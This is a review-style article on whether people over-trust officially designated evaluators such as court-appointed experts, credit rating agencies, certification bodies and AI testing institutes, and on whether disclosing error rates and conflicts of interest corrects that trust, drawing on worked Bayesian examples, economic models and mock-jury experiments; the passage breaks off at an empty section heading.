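# Over-reliance on officially designated evaluators and the effect of disclosing their limits

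## Official evaluators and what over-reliance means

A designated evaluator is a person or body with official or neutral standing to assess something on other people's behalf. That standing can come from an appointment, a licence, a registration or a law. Court-appointed experts, drug regulators, credit rating agencies and certification bodies all have it, and organisations that test artificial intelligence (AI) systems are starting to acquire it. Judges, jurors, patients and investors rely on these evaluations because they mostly cannot check the matter themselves. For example, a juror cannot examine a plaintiff's lungs, and few bond investors read the underlying loan files.

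One worry about officially designating an evaluator is that people will trust it more than its accuracy warrants. The usual remedy is to disclose how often the evaluator errs, what it left out and who pays it. Both the worry and the remedy rest on assumptions about how people behave. Evidence can help assess those assumptions, but researchers must first define carefully what counts as too much trust.

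### Who is involved

Four roles recur in official evaluation: the evaluator, another party that gives the evaluator its standing, the thing being evaluated, and a decision-maker who acts on the result. The decision-maker may be a judge, a juror, a regulator, a legislator, a patient, an investor or any member of the public. Engineers and trade officials have their own terms for much of this. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing, inspection and certification, calls the thing being evaluated the "object of conformity assessment" and uses "accreditation" for the step in which another body vouches for the assessor.

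The roles can overlap. A drug regulator gets its official standing from a statute, evaluates the drug, and decides whether the company may sell it. Doctors and patients then use the approval to make their own decisions. Companies also often pay for the evaluation of their own products.

### Forms of designation

The simplest case is the court-appointed expert. Under *Rule 706. Court-Appointed Expert Witnesses*, in the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a judge may appoint any expert the parties agree on, or one of the judge's own choosing, if the expert consents. Either side may cross-examine the expert, and the judge decides whether to let the jury know that the court appointed the expert. In most civil cases the parties pay the expert, and the court sets the fee and each party's share. *Court-Appointed Neutral Economic Experts* (Sidak, 2013) draws on Sidak's own experience as an economic expert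 on damages appointed by Judge Richard Posner. Most appointees are doctors, engineers or accountants. In *Court-Appointed Experts*, a study for the research centre of the US federal courts, Cecil and Willging (1993) also found a botanist who advised on plant growth in wetlands and a theologian who testified on "secular humanism".

By statute, a company may not sell a new drug in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration has reviewed the company's evidence that the drug is safe and effective and has approved it.

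Rating agencies, which grade how likely a borrower is to repay, get their official status by registering with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 78o–7* of the U.S. Code lets an agency register as a "nationally recognized statistical rating organization". Moody's and S&P both have this designation.

Certification bodies inspect a product or process against a standard and issue a certificate. For some high-risk AI systems, the European Union's AI Act gives this job to "notified bodies". Under the Act's article *Identification numbers and lists of notified bodies* (2024), the European Commission assigns each body a single number and keeps a public list of the activities each body covers.

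People and organisations that test AI systems, here called AI evaluators, can now also gain official standing. California will bar unregistered auditors from conducting certain AI audits starting in January 2029, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) summarises a second law, which provides for a state agency to designate "independent verification organizations".

Governments also run AI institutes. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. A recent executive order requires agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", as ExecutiveGov reported in *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. CAISSI tests leading models and their safeguards, and it works with private firms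 on new tests. For example, Scale AI developed DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and harmful uses, under a partnership with CAISSI, as FedScoop reported in *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*.

These forms of official status mean quite different things, and a reader could easily overestimate them. Rule 706 sets no threshold of accuracy. The law on rating agencies is more detailed. The SEC must refuse registration if, for instance, it finds that an agency lacks the money and management to "consistently produce credit ratings with integrity". Yet neither the SEC nor any state may regulate the substance of the ratings or the methods behind them. Congress also anticipated that investors might mistake registration for an official endorsement. An agency may truthfully state that it is registered, but the U.S. Code forbids it to imply that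 the government has approved it or judged its abilities.

That law does address accuracy, but only indirectly. Applicants must file statistics on how their past ratings performed, and when the SEC considers suspending an agency for one class of securities, it must examine whether the agency has failed over a sustained period to rate that class accurately. Neither requirement amounts to a published error rate. The 2020 edition of the ISO/IEC vocabulary added entries for "impartiality" and "independence". Both are desirable in an evaluator, but an impartial, independent evaluator can still be wrong much of the time.

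### Influence and over-reliance

Reliance is the weight a decision-maker gives to an evaluation. Over-reliance is giving an evaluation more weight than its reliability warrants. Identifying over-reliance requires knowing both the weight given and the evaluation's reliability, and the reliability is harder to observe.

Court-appointed experts show the difficulty. Cecil and Willging asked federal judges whether the disputed issue in their case had come out consistently with the appointed expert's advice or testimony. Only two of the 58 who answered said it had not. In one case, a large group of workers claimed damages over their working conditions, and a court-appointed physician examined each of them. The jury knew the court had appointed the physician. It followed the physician's finding for each worker, sometimes for the plaintiff and sometimes for the defendant, and discounted the experts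 on both sides.

The physician influenced the jury very heavily. Whether this was over-reliance depends on how often the physician was right, which nobody recorded. If the examinations were sound, the jury could not have done better than to follow them case by case. A jury that compromised between the physician and the paid experts would have looked more independent but reached worse verdicts.

There is also a decent reason to give a neutral expert extra weight. The committee that drafted the Federal Rules of Evidence noted the claim that appointed experts acquire an undeserved "aura of infallibility", but set it against its concern about litigants who shop for experts and experts who are for sale. One judge told Cecil and Willging that jurors ought to know when an expert is not on a party's payroll, because that is relevant to credibility. Cecil and Willging had the impression that no judge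 they interviewed doubted the relevance, but the judges disagreed about whether to tell the jury. For Cecil and Willging, the open question was whether jurors could take the fact into account without being "unduly impressed".

The status effect is the extra weight an evaluation gets because its source is official or neutral, with its content held fixed. If people follow a report more closely under a government institute's letterhead than they follow the same report under a consultancy's, the difference is a status effect. Whether it is a mistake depends on whether the letterhead predicts accuracy. Sensitivity to quality is how much more weight a decision-maker gives to sound evaluations than to weak ones. Someone deeply impressed by official status can still notice a shoddy method, and distrusting officials doesn't make someone able to tell good work from bad.

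### A worked example

An example with invented numbers makes the definition of over-reliance exact. Suppose that 20% of AI systems of a certain kind are dangerous. An evaluator's test catches 60% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. A new system of this kind passes the test.

Out of 1,000 such systems, 200 would be dangerous and 800 safe. The test flags 120 of the dangerous systems and passes the other 80. It also flags 80 of the safe ones and passes the other 720. Of the 800 systems that pass, 80 are dangerous, so a system that passes has a 10% chance of being dangerous.

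Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, does the same calculation in one line (the upright bar means "given"):

P(dangerous | pass) = P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) ÷ [P(pass | dangerous) × P(dangerous) + P(pass | safe) × P(safe)]

Substituting the numbers gives 0.4 × 0.2 ÷ (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.8), or 0.08 ÷ (0.08 + 0.72), which is 10%. A reader who starts at 20% is right to let the evaluator halve their estimate of the danger.

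Now suppose a reader believes, perhaps because the evaluator is official, that the test catches 95% of dangerous systems. The reader then expects only 5% of dangerous systems to pass, and so estimates the risk as 0.01 ÷ (0.01 + 0.72), or about 1.4%. The true figure is still 10%, so the reader understates the risk about sevenfold, and this gap is over-reliance. If the test really did catch 95%, the same drop from 20% to 1.4% would be correct, so nobody could identify over-reliance by looking at the reader alone.

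Over-trusting the test misleads the reader much more after a pass than after a flag. If the test flags a system, the true chance of danger is 0.12 ÷ (0.12 + 0.08), or 60%, and the reader makes a modest error by putting it at about 70%. The error is larger after a pass because the chance of danger then depends heavily on how many dangerous systems the test misses, and the reader believes the miss rate is 5% when it is 40%.

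The same arithmetic shows why neutrality can deserve weight. Suppose a developer quietly hires three evaluators, each as good as the one above and making errors independently, and publishes a single pass if it gets any. A dangerous system fails all three tests only 21.6% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so it gets at least one pass 78.4% of the time. A safe system almost always gets one. After a published pass, the chance of danger is about 16%, hardly below where it started. A pass from a neutral evaluator who tests once and reports the result either way lowers it to 10%. Readers are therefore right to give the neutral evaluator more weight, even though it is no more skilled than the others.

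In real cases, the number that is hard to obtain is the one set at 60% in the invented example. One way to estimate it is a proficiency test, in which the organisers give an examiner samples whose true answers they already know. A blind test, in which the examiner does not know it is a test, is a better guide to ordinary work.

### What disclosure could do

Disclosure of limits means telling the decision-maker what the evaluator did not test, how often the method is wrong, and how uncertain the result is. Conflict-of-interest disclosure means telling them who pays the evaluator or could otherwise influence it. One form of influence is editorial control, the power to decide what an evaluation report contains and whether to publish it.

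Both kinds affect how much a pass is worth. The developer with three evaluators shows how a conflict can weaken a pass without making any single test worse. Gaps in coverage can do the same. Suppose a test catches 95% of the dangers it looks for, but half of all dangerous systems are dangerous only in ways it doesn't look for, so it flags those no more often than safe ones. Its overall catch rate is then 52.5%, and a pass leaves the chance of danger at nearly 12%, much higher than a reader given only the accurate 95% figure would expect.

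Disclosure might affect an over-trusting reader in three ways. It might correct the believed error rate, so that a reader who learns that the test catches 60% recalculates and moves from 1.4% to 10%. It might instead lower the reader's trust in all evaluations alike. That reader could also end up at 10%, but by luck, having learned nothing about this particular test. Or disclosure might help the reader tell strong evaluations from weak ones.

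These outcomes can look identical when there is only one evaluator, but adding a second shows the difference. Suppose the new evaluator actually catches 95% of dangerous systems, has the same 10% false alarm rate as the first, and tests the same number of systems. The table shows the probability that a system is dangerous, as different readers would judge it after a pass.

| Reader | Pass from the weak evaluator (catches 60%) | Pass from the strong evaluator (catches 95%) |
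|---|---|---|
| Believes both catch 95% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Learns only the average catch rate, 77.5% | 5.9% | 5.9% |
| Stops trusting tests altogether | 20% | 20% |
| Learns each catch rate and uses it | 10% | 1.4% |

The reader who knows only the average correctly believes that 5.9% of all the systems that pass are dangerous, but is too relaxed about one evaluator and too worried about the other. The reader who has given up on tests no longer over-relies on them, but overstates the danger more than fourteenfold when the strong evaluator passes a system. If that reader is a regulator, safe products stay off the market, and an evaluator gains nothing by doing better work.

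The strictest test of disclosure as a safeguard is whether it helps people tell strong evaluations from weak ones. Neither general suspicion nor the right average level of trust will make a reader treat a pass from a strong evaluation differently from a pass from a weak one. This is also the hardest test to study, because researchers have to show people both good and weak reports, with and without a warning. A study that uses only a weak report can show whether the warning lowers trust in that report, but not whether it would also lower trust in a good one.

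## Theories of why official status earns extra trust

Whether disclosure corrects over-reliance depends on what causes the over-reliance. A reader who wrongly believes that an official test catches 95% of dangerous systems may only need the correct figure. A fund manager who follows a rating because the law requires it would still follow it after learning its error rate. Philosophers, psychologists, lawyers and economists have given different explanations for why people follow designated evaluators, and these explanations have different implications for the effect of disclosure.

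### Judging experts by indirect signs

Judge Learned Hand observed in 1901 that courts call experts because jurors don't know the subject, then ask the same jurors to choose between experts who disagree. Cheng, Currier and Hampton point out in *Embracing Deference* (2023) that judges and the officials who run administrative proceedings face the same problem.

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can ever have good grounds for believing one expert over another. He distinguishes being an expert from having a reputation as one. An expert must have many true beliefs and the skill to apply them to new questions. A novice sees only outward signs, and Goldman lists five: the arguments the experts give, how many other experts agree, what third parties think of them (including their formal credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

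Official designation works like a credential. In Goldman's account, a degree or an accreditation means that some authority was satisfied with the holder's methods and knowledge, so it is only as good as that authority's judgement. A juror who trusts a court-appointed physician is trusting a judge's choice of physician, and the judge is usually a novice too. Designation also tends to remove another sign of expertise, which is how well an expert answers an opponent's objections. When two experts disagree, a novice can notice that one answers every objection and the other answers none, though Goldman counts this as weak evidence because a well-coached witness can fake it. A designated evaluator who reports alone has no opponent, so the reader relies more on the title.

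Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence a novice can get. Many expert claims become easy to check later, even if judging them seems to require expertise the novice lacks. For example, anyone in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130 will know whether there is an eclipse, though almost nobody today can work that out. Someone who keeps getting such questions right must know something that others don't. By this reasoning, it should be fairly easy to judge whether credit ratings deserve trust, because bonds eventually default or pay. By contrast, it may never become obvious to anyone whether a chemical caused one plaintiff's cancer. And Goldman concedes that a juror can't leave the courtroom to look up a witness's record.

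Counting endorsements is riskier than it looks. Goldman shows why with Bayes' rule, and his argument applies directly to official bodies that accept one another's findings. Take the evaluator from the worked example above, who passes 90% of safe systems and 40% of dangerous ones. Now a second body approves the same system. Together, the two approvals favour "safe" over "dangerous" by this ratio:

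[P(first passes | safe) ÷ P(first passes | dangerous)] × [P(second passes | first passed, safe) ÷ P(second passes | first passed, dangerous)]

The first bracket is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. If the second body copies the first, the second bracket is 1 ÷ 1, so its approval adds nothing and the chance of danger stays at 10%. The same is true if it copies only 80% of the time, provided it is just as likely to copy a mistake as a correct result. If the second body had run its own equally good test, with independent errors, the combined ratio would be 2.25 × 2.25, or about 5.1, and the chance of danger would fall to under 5%. A reader who sees two official seals usually can't tell whether the second body ran its own test or copied the first.

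Brewer (1998), in *Scientific expert testimony and intellectual due process*, is much more pessimistic, arguing that choosing soundly between competing scientists requires understanding the aims and methods of science. Most judges and jurors lack that understanding, so they rely on credentials, reputation and demeanour. He calls the resulting choices "epistemically arbitrary" and holds that a verdict resting on one often lacks legal justification too. The legal system would then be violating a norm he calls intellectual due process, which forbids courts from reasoning arbitrarily when they apply the law to individuals.

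The two disagree about how much a novice needs to know. Goldman replies to this kind of scepticism that a novice may lack an expert's reasons for a conclusion but still have reasons to think that those reasons are good. That seems right, but it helps an actual juror only if the juror has some evidence that the sign is associated with accuracy, and for official status that evidence is often missing. If indirect signs explain the status effect, people should give official evaluators less weight once they learn that the designation is a poor guide to accuracy, or once they can see a track record.

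### The source as a shortcut

Psychologists describe a less deliberate process. In the early 1980s, Shelly Chaiken proposed the heuristic-systematic model of persuasion, and Richard Petty and John Cacioppo separately proposed the elaboration likelihood model. In both, people weigh the content of a message when they are able and motivated to. Otherwise they go by surface features, such as the message's length, the number of arguments or who is speaking.

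Hans and Saks (2018) write in *Improving Judge & Jury Evaluation of Scientific Evidence* that jurors and judges overwhelmed by technical testimony are likely to rely instead on the characteristics of the witness. They also report research in which laypeople paid little attention to whether anyone had tested a claim empirically and relied more on the witness's background and experience. They note that credentials can be informative but don't help anyone choose between experts when opposing lawyers hire equally impressive ones.

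An experiment by Joel Cooper and Isaac Neuhaus (2000), described in The Jury Expert, a publication for trial lawyers, shows this mechanism. Mock jurors heard a civil case about whether PCBs, a group of industrial chemicals, had caused a plaintiff's cancer. The expert explained the animal studies in either plain words or dense medical vocabulary, and received either very high or very low pay. When the expert spoke plainly, the pay made no difference to the jurors. When they couldn't follow the testimony, they found the low-paid expert more persuasive.

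That result supports the shortcut models, but it also fits Goldman's account, because a confused juror might sensibly rely on high pay as a sign of possible bias. On either view, simplifying a report should shrink the status effect. Varying jurors' motivation would better distinguish the two accounts. The shortcut models predict a smaller status effect when jurors have more at stake, because they will read more carefully. But if jurors have no means of checking a lung scan, as Goldman's account suggests, caring more won't help, and the status effect should stay about the same.

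The difference also affects who is at risk. On the shortcut account, an expert who is tired or busy may over-rely as badly as a layperson. People can also mix the two kinds of processing, as Hans and Saks note, so a reader may study a report's methods closely and still trust it somewhat more because of its official letterhead.

### Cover from blame and legal compulsion

Both of those accounts assume that people follow an evaluation because they believe it. Sometimes they follow it for other reasons.

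Frank Partnoy's *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), a law review article on credit rating agencies, is the main source for the legal version. Partnoy argued that regulators changed what the agencies were selling when they began to refer to ratings in rules on what banks, funds and insurers may hold. A high rating then gave its holder legal privileges, and he called such ratings "regulatory licences". A borrower needs the licence whether or not anyone learns anything from the rating, so an agency can prosper even if its ratings give investors very little information. This argument challenged the standard view that an agency depended on its reputation and would lose customers if its ratings proved wrong.

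After a run of bad ratings, demand should fall if reputation sustains the agencies, but hold up until the rules change if licences do.

Legal compulsion also works unevenly. If a rule lets a fund hold only highly rated bonds, its manager can't buy a bond whose low rating seems mistaken, but can still avoid one that seems rated too high. The manager may not want to avoid it, though. If other investors share the doubt, the bond will pay extra interest while the rule still counts it as safe, so the manager may buy more of it because of the rating error.

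Blame has a similar effect even without a law. An official who followed an approved evaluation can point to it if something goes wrong, while one who overruled it takes the blame alone. An example with invented numbers shows how little the decision can depend on the evaluator's accuracy. Suppose an official must decide whether to clear a product that passed its test. If she clears it and it causes harm, her loss is 10 units, because the evaluator shares the blame. If she overrules the pass, her loss from the dispute is 5 units whatever happens later.

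Clearing the product is the better choice for her as long as she thinks the chance of harm is below 50%, whether she puts it at 1.4%, as the over-trusting reader did in the worked example, or at the true 10%. An observer would see the same deference in both cases. She may be over-relying on the pass even if her beliefs about it are correct.

If people trust official evaluators more because doing so protects them from blame or because a rule requires it, the effect of official status should be larger among people who are accountable for their decisions or bound by such a rule, and smaller when the same people give a private opinion. Experiments with volunteers, who face neither blame nor regulation, would then mostly fail to detect the effect.

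### How trust changes the evaluator

This section has so far treated the evaluator's accuracy as fixed. In economists' models, the evaluator chooses how accurate to be, partly in response to how much people trust it.

*The Credit Ratings Game* (2012), by Patrick Bolton, Xavier Freixas and Joel Shapiro, models this for credit ratings. The players are a rating agency, a company that wants to sell an investment, and investors. The investment is good or bad with equal probability, and nobody knows which. The agency receives a private signal that is right with probability *e*, then offers the company a favourable or unfavourable rating for a fee. The company pays only if it uses the rating, and it has no use for an unfavourable one.

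Some investors are trusting and take ratings at face value. The rest are sophisticated and work out what the agency has an incentive to say. Good investments never default, and bad ones default with probability *p*. If the agency rates an investment favourably despite a bad signal and the investment then defaults, the agency is exposed and loses its reputation, which is worth ρ in future profits.

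After a bad signal an honest agency earns no fee and keeps its reputation. A dishonest one earns the fee, φ, and loses its reputation with probability *e* × *p*, the chance that the investment is bad and also defaults. The agency therefore inflates the rating when

φ > *e* × *p* × ρ

An agency can charge more for an inflated rating when more investors are trusting. Sophisticated investors ignore an agency that they know to be inflating its ratings, so the fee depends only on what trusting investors will pay. Suppose the agency's signal is right 90% of the time, bad investments default half the time, and the agency's reputation is worth 100. Its expected loss from lying is then 0.9 × 0.5 × 100 = 45. Suppose also that a favourable rating would be worth 80 to the company if every investor believed it, and proportionally less if fewer did. If 40% of investors are trusting, an inflated rating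 sells for 32, which is less than the expected loss, so the agency stays honest. If 70% are trusting, it sells for 56, and the agency inflates. Extra trust alone makes the ratings worse, since the agency is equally skilled in both cases.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro also find that competition can make matters worse, because a company with two agencies to choose from can shop for the better rating. They suggest making companies pay before they know the rating and requiring agencies to publish every rating they produce.

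Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models certification without dishonesty or gullible buyers. A seller knows the quality of a good, but buyers do not. A certifier can observe the quality perfectly and at no cost. It announces a fee and a rule for what it will reveal, and sticks to both. The seller decides whether to pay, and then the buyers, who understand all of this, bid against each other. The seller earns the price minus any fee paid, and the certifier earns the fee.

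Lizzeri shows that a monopoly certifier may reveal only whether quality meets a minimal standard. To see why, suppose quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, each good is worth its quality to buyers, and the certifier gives the same certificate to every seller who pays. Buyers offer 50, the average quality, for a certified good. They offer nothing for an uncertified one, because they assume that only the worst seller would go without a certificate. Every seller will therefore pay a fee of just under 50.

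If the certifier revealed exact quality instead, sellers of poor goods would not buy a certificate. Its best fee would be 25, which only the better half of sellers would pay, so it would earn an average of 12.5 per seller. It earns almost four times as much by revealing nothing. The certifier then takes nearly the whole price of the goods, and buyers learn nothing from the certificate, since they would have paid 50 for an average good anyway.

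The buyers in this model do not over-rely on the certificate, because they know exactly what it is worth. But a certificate that every seller needs can look very influential to outsiders even if it carries no information. Lizzeri finds that competition among certifiers can lead them to reveal everything, while Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro find that competition among credit rating agencies encourages issuers to shop for favorable ratings. Whether a second evaluator helps therefore depends on whether clients can hide the results they dislike.

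The two models, which don't measure real markets, show that client payment and dependence on the evaluator can weaken its incentive to be accurate or informative. In the ratings model, trust weakens that incentive further.

### The case for deferring

Deference can still be reasonable. Goldman holds that a novice with nothing else to go on is justified in trusting an expert with no interest in the outcome over one with a clear interest. He cites a study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues (1999) of published reports on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by non-profit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Companies may have sponsored work on better drugs, so the gap doesn't prove that their studies were wrong, but it still gives readers a reason to consider who sponsored a study.

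Deference can also be the best policy towards an evaluator who errs often. Suppose a question has two possible answers, a neutral expert is right 80% of the time, a juror working alone is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 44% of cases, and in those cases the expert is right about 73% of the time. A juror who overrules the expert on their own judgement alone therefore lowers their chance of being right.

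In *The Common Law Theory of Experts* (1993), Joseph Miller and Ronald Allen describe courts as choosing between educating jurors until they can decide for themselves and asking them to defer to experts. American courts mostly claim to educate. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the US Supreme Court told trial judges to assess for themselves whether expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. Jury instructions take a similar approach, as Cheng documents in *The Consensus Rule* (2022). Federal courts in one circuit tell jurors to judge experts as they would any other witness, and Oklahoma courts tell them that they need not surrender their judgement to anyone's training or experience.

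Cheng thinks educating jurors cannot work in the time available. They may not need 10,000 hours to follow a scientific dispute, he writes, but they surely need more than ten. He would have courts ask whether the scientific community believes that a drug causes a disease, rather than whether it does. Courts already do something similar in medical malpractice cases, where jurors defer to experts on the standard of care.

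Allen (1994), in *Expertise and the Daubert Decision*, defends educating jurors. He argues that what matters is whether the jury as a whole understands the evidence, and that six to twelve people chosen at random have enough talent among them that very few cases would be too hard for them all. He thinks juries are probably better placed than judges to master a technical subject. Hans and Saks offer some support from malpractice cases, where studies generally find that verdicts agree with the confidential opinions of neutral physicians. But the verdicts alone don't show how jurors reached them, and some jurors may have reached the right answer by deferring to the right witness.

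Other scholars take a position between the two. Evans, a social scientist at Cardiff University, accepts reasoning from consensus but wants judges to keep holding a hearing. They would use that reasoning there to decide which experts may testify and how much weight their testimony deserves. This gives a judge a better chance of discovering that an apparent consensus consists of people repeating one another, the danger shown by Goldman's calculation.

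Cheng recommends deferring to a whole expert community, so his argument gives less support for deferring to a single member of it, such as an appointed expert or a licensed laboratory. That support depends on whether the designation picks out people who share the community's knowledge, and on whether the evaluator is free to report what it finds. Even when deference is justified, a juror who always follows the neutral expert will be right more often than one who doesn't, but will also follow the expert when the expert's work is careless. Education, where it succeeds, gives jurors some ability to tell careful work from careless work.

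### What disclosure should do

If people rely on status because they lack better evidence, disclosure should work well. An error rate summarizes an evaluator's track record, which Goldman thinks is the evidence novices most need and seldom have. Conflict-of-interest disclosure provides another of the signs he says novices can use to judge experts. Readers who get both kinds of information for several evaluators should trust the accurate ones more and the inaccurate ones less.

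Learning an expert's error rate sometimes shouldn't change a juror's verdict. A juror advised by an expert who is right 80% of the time should still follow the expert after learning that one opinion in five is wrong, because the juror's own judgement is worse. But the juror should adjust their confidence. An experiment that records only verdicts could mistake the unchanged verdict for a failure of disclosure.

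Readers also have to be able to interpret what they learn. Brewer's scepticism applies to error rates too, because an error rate is itself an expert claim. Somebody chose the test cases and decided what counted as an error, and a novice can't easily tell whether those choices suit the case at hand. The arithmetic is also hard. Suppose a DNA profile matches one person in a million, but the laboratory wrongly reports a match once in every thousand comparisons. The chance of a false match is then about one in a thousand, and the one-in-a-million figure hardly affects it. Hans and Saks report that people adjust too little for laboratory error rates, and that even physicians sometimes misread a positive screening test when they have all the numbers they need.

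Shortcut processing makes this worse. The shortcut models predict that a reader who has stopped weighing content will skip a page of limits or treat its mere presence as a reason for general suspicion. Presentation should then matter a great deal. Hans and Saks recommend the methods of the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, who favours counts of cases over conditional probabilities. A reader told that "of every 800 systems that pass, 80 are dangerous" doesn't have to work out how likely a passing system is to be dangerous, as they would if told only that "the test has a 60% detection rate".

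Disclosing an evaluator's limits has little effect when the law requires people to rely on its ratings. A fund that may hold only highly rated bonds must follow that rule even if the rating agency is open about its mistakes, so the remedy is to change the rule.

Disclosure works slightly differently in the case of blame, because it creates a record as well as informing the reader. The official in the example above already knew that the chance of harm was 10%, so telling her again has no effect. But if the report states prominently that the test misses 40% of dangerous products, she may find it harder to use a pass as an excuse. If the blame she would face after a harm rises from 10 units to 60, her expected loss from clearing the product becomes 6 units, so it is safer to overrule the pass and lose 5. Standard caveats that appear on every report would probably not have this effect, since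 everyone else ignores them too.

Disclosure may do the most good where it changes the evaluator's behaviour. In the credit rating example, the agency inflates its ratings when 70% of investors are trusting, but rates honestly once that share falls below about 56%. A warning that lowers the share to 50% therefore protects every investor, including the half who never read it, while a warning that lowers it only to 60% leaves the ratings unchanged. In Lizzeri's model, buyers already understand the certifier's incentives, so telling them who pays it would achieve nothing, but requiring it to publish the quality it observed would make a difference. Experiments that give people a finished report cannot detect any of these effects, because the evaluator has no chance to respond.

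## Experiments on whether official status adds weight

Most experiments on the effect of official status are mock trials, in which volunteers act as jurors in an invented case. Some also vary the content or quality of the testimony. Results across the experiments conflict, probably in part because only some of them added the neutral expert to a dispute between two other experts.

### Court-appointed experts

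In *Of Juries and Court-Appointed Experts*, Brekke, Enko and colleagues (1991) showed a videotaped re-enactment of a rape trial to 686 registered voters, of whom 540 deliberated as jurors and 146 were alternates who did not. A control group saw no expert. The others heard an expert testify about either a polygraph test or rape trauma syndrome, a pattern of psychological reactions to rape. The expert appeared either in the usual adversarial role or as a neutral witness, and gave either a one-sided or a balanced account. The researchers used every combination of these conditions, so they could compare the same kind of testimony with and without neutral status.

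Jurors gave the neutral expert no extra weight. Hearing from one didn't lower their opinion of the trial's fairness or the judge's competence either. But the jurors who deliberated responded less to the content of the testimony when the expert was neutral.

An example with invented numbers shows how both findings can be true. Suppose 60% of jurors accept a party expert's conclusion when the testimony is one-sided and 40% accept it when the testimony is balanced, while 50% accept a neutral expert's conclusion in both cases. On average, each expert persuades half the jurors, so the neutral one has no advantage. But only the jurors who heard the party expert were affected by whether the testimony was balanced. Brekke and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern. It resembles a loss of sensitivity to quality, though balanced testimony isn't always better.

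The shortcut models described above easily explain the pattern, since neutral status gives jurors a reason to stop weighing the content of the testimony. But jurors might instead have paid unusually close attention to the party experts because they suspected bias. In that case, they gave the neutral expert an ordinary level of attention, and neutrality didn't make them careless.

The finding of no extra weight is also uncertain, because the experiment could have missed a difference of five or ten percentage points in verdicts. About 305 people heard each kind of expert, if the groups were equal in size, and jurors who deliberate together influence one another.

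Cooper and Hall (2000), in *Reaction of mock jurors to testimony of a court appointed expert*, got a very different result. Mock jurors heard a civil case about a car accident injury. Each side had its own medical expert, and in some versions a court-appointed expert also testified, siding with either the plaintiff or the defendant. The plaintiff was always an individual, and the defendant was either an individual or a corporation. Jurors sided with the court's expert in every condition except when that expert favoured a corporate defendant.

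The court's expert also broke a tie between the other two experts, so this result is weaker evidence of a status effect than it looks. Suppose a juror starts with no view of the case and thinks each of the three experts is right 70% of the time, with independent errors. If two experts disagree, the juror stays at 50%. When the third agrees with one side, the chance that this side is right rises to 70%. The juror should therefore follow the third expert even if the court's appointment adds no weight. To isolate the status effect, an experiment would need to compare the court's expert with a third expert hired by one of the parties.

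The number of experts on each side doesn't explain the exception, though. When the court's expert favoured a corporation, two of the three experts were on the corporation's side, and the jurors still didn't follow them. They may have sympathised with an injured individual or assumed that a company could afford to pay. Either way, the neutral expert's opinion did not override their other reasons for deciding the case.

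In an earlier press release, the US National Science Foundation, which funded the research by Cooper and Hall, reported more cautiously that a court-appointed expert "did not automatically convince or influence jurors more" than the parties' experts (NSF, 1995). That statement is compatible with the 2000 paper because of the exception for corporate defendants, but someone who read only the press release would expect a much weaker effect.

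The conflict between Brekke and colleagues and Cooper and Hall is therefore smaller than it seems. Brekke and colleagues compared neutral with partisan testimony and found no difference in weight. Cooper and Hall added a neutral expert to two partisan ones and found that jurors usually sided with the added expert, which they might have done even if that expert had not been neutral. Neutrality could still have mattered in Cooper and Hall's trial, because jurors who hear two hired experts contradict each other need some way to choose between them. The two experiments also differed in the type of case and the type of evidence, so it is unclear which difference explains their differing results.

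### Experts who do not know who hired them

An experiment on "blind" experts avoids the problem of the third voice. A litigant who wants a blind opinion asks an intermediary, who chooses and pays an expert who reviews the case without knowing which side made the request. Robertson and Yokum (2012), in *The Effect of Blinded Experts on Juror Verdicts*, showed 275 mock jurors an online video of a staged medical malpractice trial. Two medical experts testified in every version. One of them was blind in every version except the control, in which neither was.

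Jurors found the blind experts significantly more credible. A blind expert for the plaintiff roughly doubled the odds of a verdict for the plaintiff, and one for the defendant roughly halved them. In the control group, 46% of jurors found negligence, although the researchers had written negligent care into the case. Doubling those odds gives about 63%, and halving them gives about 30%. Blind experts also raised or lowered the damages jurors awarded by more than $100,000.

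Because the number of experts stayed at two, jurors couldn't have been following a majority, which makes this experiment the strongest evidence from mock trials that neutral standing adds weight. But the court had not appointed the blind expert, so the result shows the influence of a neutral procedure rather than of an official title. The researchers also varied whether the judge gave jurors an instruction explaining blinding, and concluded that a litigant might sensibly use a blind expert even without that instruction.

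The extra weight may well be justified. Robertson and Yokum cite a comparison by Gitlin and colleagues (2004) of radiologists' readings in asbestos cases. Radiologists working for plaintiffs' lawyers found abnormalities 95.9% of the time, while a panel of "independent" radiologists found them 4.5% of the time. Neither figure is reliable, since defence lawyers had commissioned the independent panel. But a gap that large gives jurors a good reason to prefer an expert who doesn't know which answer the client wants. Blinding alone would not stop a litigant from requesting several opinions and using only the most favourable one, as in the earlier example of the developer who hires three evaluators.

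The blind expert's advantage may come from jurors discounting the ordinary hired expert rather than placing special faith in the neutral one. The experiments on pay in Cooper and Neuhaus's *Hired Gun Effect* (2000) suggest this possibility. The NSF release likewise reported that jurors thought less of highly paid experts whom they assumed to testify often, whatever those experts said. An experiment could separate the two explanations by adding a witness whose source of payment jurors don't know.

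Later experiments found that the effect depends on which side the expert supports. *Mock Juror and Jury Assessment of Blinded Expert Witnesses* (2016) extended the work to civil jury deliberations and criminal verdicts. Blinding strongly affected how credible jurors found an expert during deliberation, though other facts of the case and competing cultural values also mattered. In the criminal trial, a blinded defence expert made a not guilty verdict more likely, but a blinded prosecution expert had no similar effect. The burden of proof may explain this difference, since one credible defence expert can create a reasonable doubt, but one credible prosecution expert may not remove every doubt.

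### Evidence that a judge has admitted

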